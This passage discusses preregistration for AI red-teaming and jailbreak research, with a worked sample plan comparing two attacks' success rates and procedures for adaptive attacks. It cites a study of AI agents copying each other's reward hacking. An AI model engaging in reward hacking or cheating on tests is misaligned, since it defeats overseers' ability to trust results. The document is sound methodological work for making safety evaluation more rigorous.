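The sceptic's most practical objection is that language researchers mostly reuse existing datasets, so they could look at the data, drop the ideas that fail and register only the one that works. In a clinical trial, by contrast, researchers register before the first patient receives treatment. The supporter suggests registering before anyone collects the data. The sceptic replies that each dataset would then support only one registered study, and the supporter answers that more new test sets would be a good thing.

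For red-teaming, the supporter's answer is convincing. An author can explore freely on development objectives and register only the most promising attack for testing on held-out objectives. The abandoned attacks stay hidden, which is a loss to other researchers, but they don't inflate the selected attack's score. Registration is much less useful when the list of objectives is public, because the author could have tested attacks on it privately before registering.

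The sceptic also worries that registered papers will gain prestige and draw people away from exploration. This would harm red-teaming, where people often find new weaknesses by trying things without a hypothesis. Reviewers can limit the harm by requiring registration only for claims that one method beats another.

More recent proposals address AI evaluation itself. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a step-by-step protocol in which evaluators register after setting their goals, design and project plan. They can return to earlier stages if they document the changes. By contrast, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reporting finished evaluations and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries.

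*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template that also covers pilot work, including how many prompts the researchers tried and on which models. Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because researchers can run many and report only one.

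### Evidence that registration changes results

In a large project that repeated psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro cites early evidence from fields like psychology that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But one of the comparisons Vaccaro cites, by van den Akker and colleagues in 2024, found that preregistered psychology studies had no lower share of positive results than studies that weren't preregistered.

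Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret because, as Hofman and colleagues point out, the researchers who choose to register may already be more careful.

Researchers can still depart from a registered plan. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined defences against jailbreaks, reports two departures from its registration. In one, the published claim about refusals of harmless requests is broader than the registered hypothesis. The paper labels the broader claim as a different statement, so readers can treat it as exploratory.

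### Registered studies of AI behaviour

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but several studies from 2026 show that it is practical. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid committed a protocol to the project's code repository. The protocol fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result.

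Vaid registered each experiment separately so that earlier results could be used in planning later ones. For example, the sample sizes came from simulations based on cheating rates in previous experiments. Vaid dated and explained every change made during an experiment, and applied Holm's correction to the comparisons within it. The pooled analysis came later, so Vaid treats the registered tests as the confirmatory results. Outsiders can't yet check any of this, because Vaid will release the protocols only with the published article.

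*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that only one of its three registered hypotheses held. One of the other two predicted that companies' reports on their models would describe certain test conditions more often than benchmark papers do, but the benchmark papers described them more often. Without a registration, an author could have presented that result as the expected one.

Jailbreak researchers have also used preregistration. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fixed each prediction and the rule for interpreting it before the experiment.

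Many of these studies offer weak evidence that their registration documents predate their experiments. Researchers often publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone edits the file. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models' behaviour drifts in long coding sessions, comes with hashes for 15 registration documents, although two of those are still drafts awaiting signature. A hash shows that a document has not changed since the hash was recorded, but it can't show that the document is older than the experiment unless an outsider recorded the hash before the experiment began. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges this problem, since only a private repository holds its freeze time. Registering the documents in a public registry beforehand solves the problem and is free.

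Even a trustworthy registration date is weaker evidence in red-teaming than in a study of people, because a researcher can run an available model privately before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the full procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect, using 11 configurations and 20 models. Configurations that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In their own registered test, six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on the new model.

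For a red-teaming comparison, the next model to be released would be a target that no author could have tuned an attack on. Both attacks would have to run on it, because if only one did, a lower score might only mean that the new model is safer.

### A sample registration

The following registration is an invented example for a comparison between a new attack, A, and an older one, B.

| Item | Commitment |
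|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A has a higher ASR than B on new objectives, tested separately on two target models |
| Smallest gap of interest | 10 percentage points |
| Target models | One named open-weight model, and the first open-weight model that any of four named developers releases after registration (if none appears within six months, the team reports only the first comparison) |
| Development history | The number of earlier versions of A, and every objective and model used to develop it |
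| Objectives | 60 for development and 240 held out, with no near-duplicates among the 300 |
| Configurations | One per attack, frozen before the final test |
| Tuning budget | Up to 20 configurations per attack, run on the development objectives against the first target model; the highest ASR wins, and fewer target responses break a tie |
| Response budget | 50 target responses per objective |
| Seeds | 1, 2 and 3 for both attacks, with the average as the score |
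| Judge | A named model that neither attack uses, grading only the response that the attack selects; a success also needs confirmation from a person who can't see which attack produced it |
| Exclusions | None after the first run; a crashed run gets one restart with the same seed and then counts as a failure |
| Test | Two-sided paired permutation test on each objective's average success |
| Correction | A threshold of 2.5% for each target model (Bonferroni) |
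| Stopping rule | All runs on a model finish before anyone computes a score, and nobody adds objectives or seeds afterwards |

The number of objectives follows from the smallest gap of interest. Assume that the paired variance is 0.25, the typical value for ASRs near 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap at the 2.5% threshold, the team needs

n = (2.24 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 237

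objectives, which the sample rounds up to 240. Averaging three seeds should reduce the variance a little, so this is a cautious figure.

The permutation test randomly swaps the labels A and B within each objective thousands of times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the measured one. With 240 objectives, a measured lead of about 7.2 points or more would be significant. A lead below about 3.7 points would put the whole 95% confidence interval under ten points, so the team could conclude that A has no advantage of the size it cares about. A lead between these values would be inconclusive. The team should state this in the registration, because it may otherwise be tempted to call a six-point lead "promising".

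The judging rule resembles Vaid's, which counted a cheat only if a program flagged it and a reader who didn't know the experimental condition confirmed it. But Vaid's readers were language models, and they also checked a random 10% of the unflagged submissions for missed cases. The sample comparison has 2,880 selected responses (240 objectives, three seeds, two attacks and two models), so people could read every response the judge accepts and a tenth of the rest.

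The rule for handling failed runs can affect a comparison's results. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues replace an invalid attack prompt with a valid one from a different attack of the same type. This avoids gaps in a benchmark that compares models, but in a comparison of attacks it could credit one method with another's success.

Two target models are still very few. Chang and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another in only 27% of pairs. Larger models may behave differently, but a win on one model doesn't establish that an attack will win on others.

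### Attacks that adapt

A red-teamer could object that preregistration doesn't suit adaptive attacks, where the attacker studies a particular defence and revises the attack until it works. Nobody can specify the final attack in advance, and testing only preregistered attacks would make models look safer than they are.

The team doesn't need to register the final attack. It can register the search procedure and its budget. Bell and Kampman make this suggestion for hyperparameters. If nobody can predict the best settings, researchers can register the method for finding them. The same reasoning applies to attacks:

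- If a program rewrites its prompts after each refusal, the team registers the program and the response budget. The prompts can differ for every objective.
- If a program searches for a good configuration, the team registers the search method, its starting point, the development objectives and the rule for choosing the winner.
- If people design the attack, the team registers who they are, how many hours they have and what they may see. When the time is up, they freeze the attack and file a second dated record, as in Hofman and colleagues' template.

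The plan can include conditional rules. Vaccaro gives the example of researchers who will switch to harder items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. A red team could register a similar rule for when both attacks succeed on nearly every development objective.

The procedure has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the team followed it. "We will adapt the attack as needed" is too vague because any change to the attack would be consistent with it. If someone has an unplanned idea halfway through, the team can pursue it, report any success as exploratory and register a new comparison on fresh objectives.

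If A's attack wins the final test, the team has shown only that this attack beats the one found for B. Another search with different random choices or different people might find a better or worse attack. To show that A's search usually finds better attacks, the team would have to repeat both searches several times, which could be expensive.

### Reporting every configuration instead

Authors could also skip registration and publish the results of everything they tried. Maple and colleagues recommend this in their work on attack configurations, arguing that it takes little extra work because anyone who reports a best score must already have run the other variants. Publishing all the results also gives readers information that a single registered comparison can't, such as whether an attack works under most settings or only one. Authors can still do this after the experiments are over, when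 it is too late to register.

The drawback is that readers must trust that the list is complete. An author can run 60 configurations and report 36 of them as the full set. In Vaccaro's simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, the measured bias ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can repeat only the analysis that the author chose to share.

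A full list of configurations also doesn't specify how to compare the attacks. If one attack has 36 configurations and another has nine, an author could compare their best scores, means or union coverages, and the choice might change which attack wins.

Researchers can use both approaches together by registering the whole set of configurations and the rule for combining their results, then reporting every result. Gringras did something close to this, listing 29 open choices and defining a main set of 18 analyses and an exploratory set of 384. For the sample comparison, the team could register the frozen configurations as the main test and promise to publish the development scores of all 20 configurations of each attack. Readers would then have one result that selection could not have inflated, and could see how much each attack depends on its settings.
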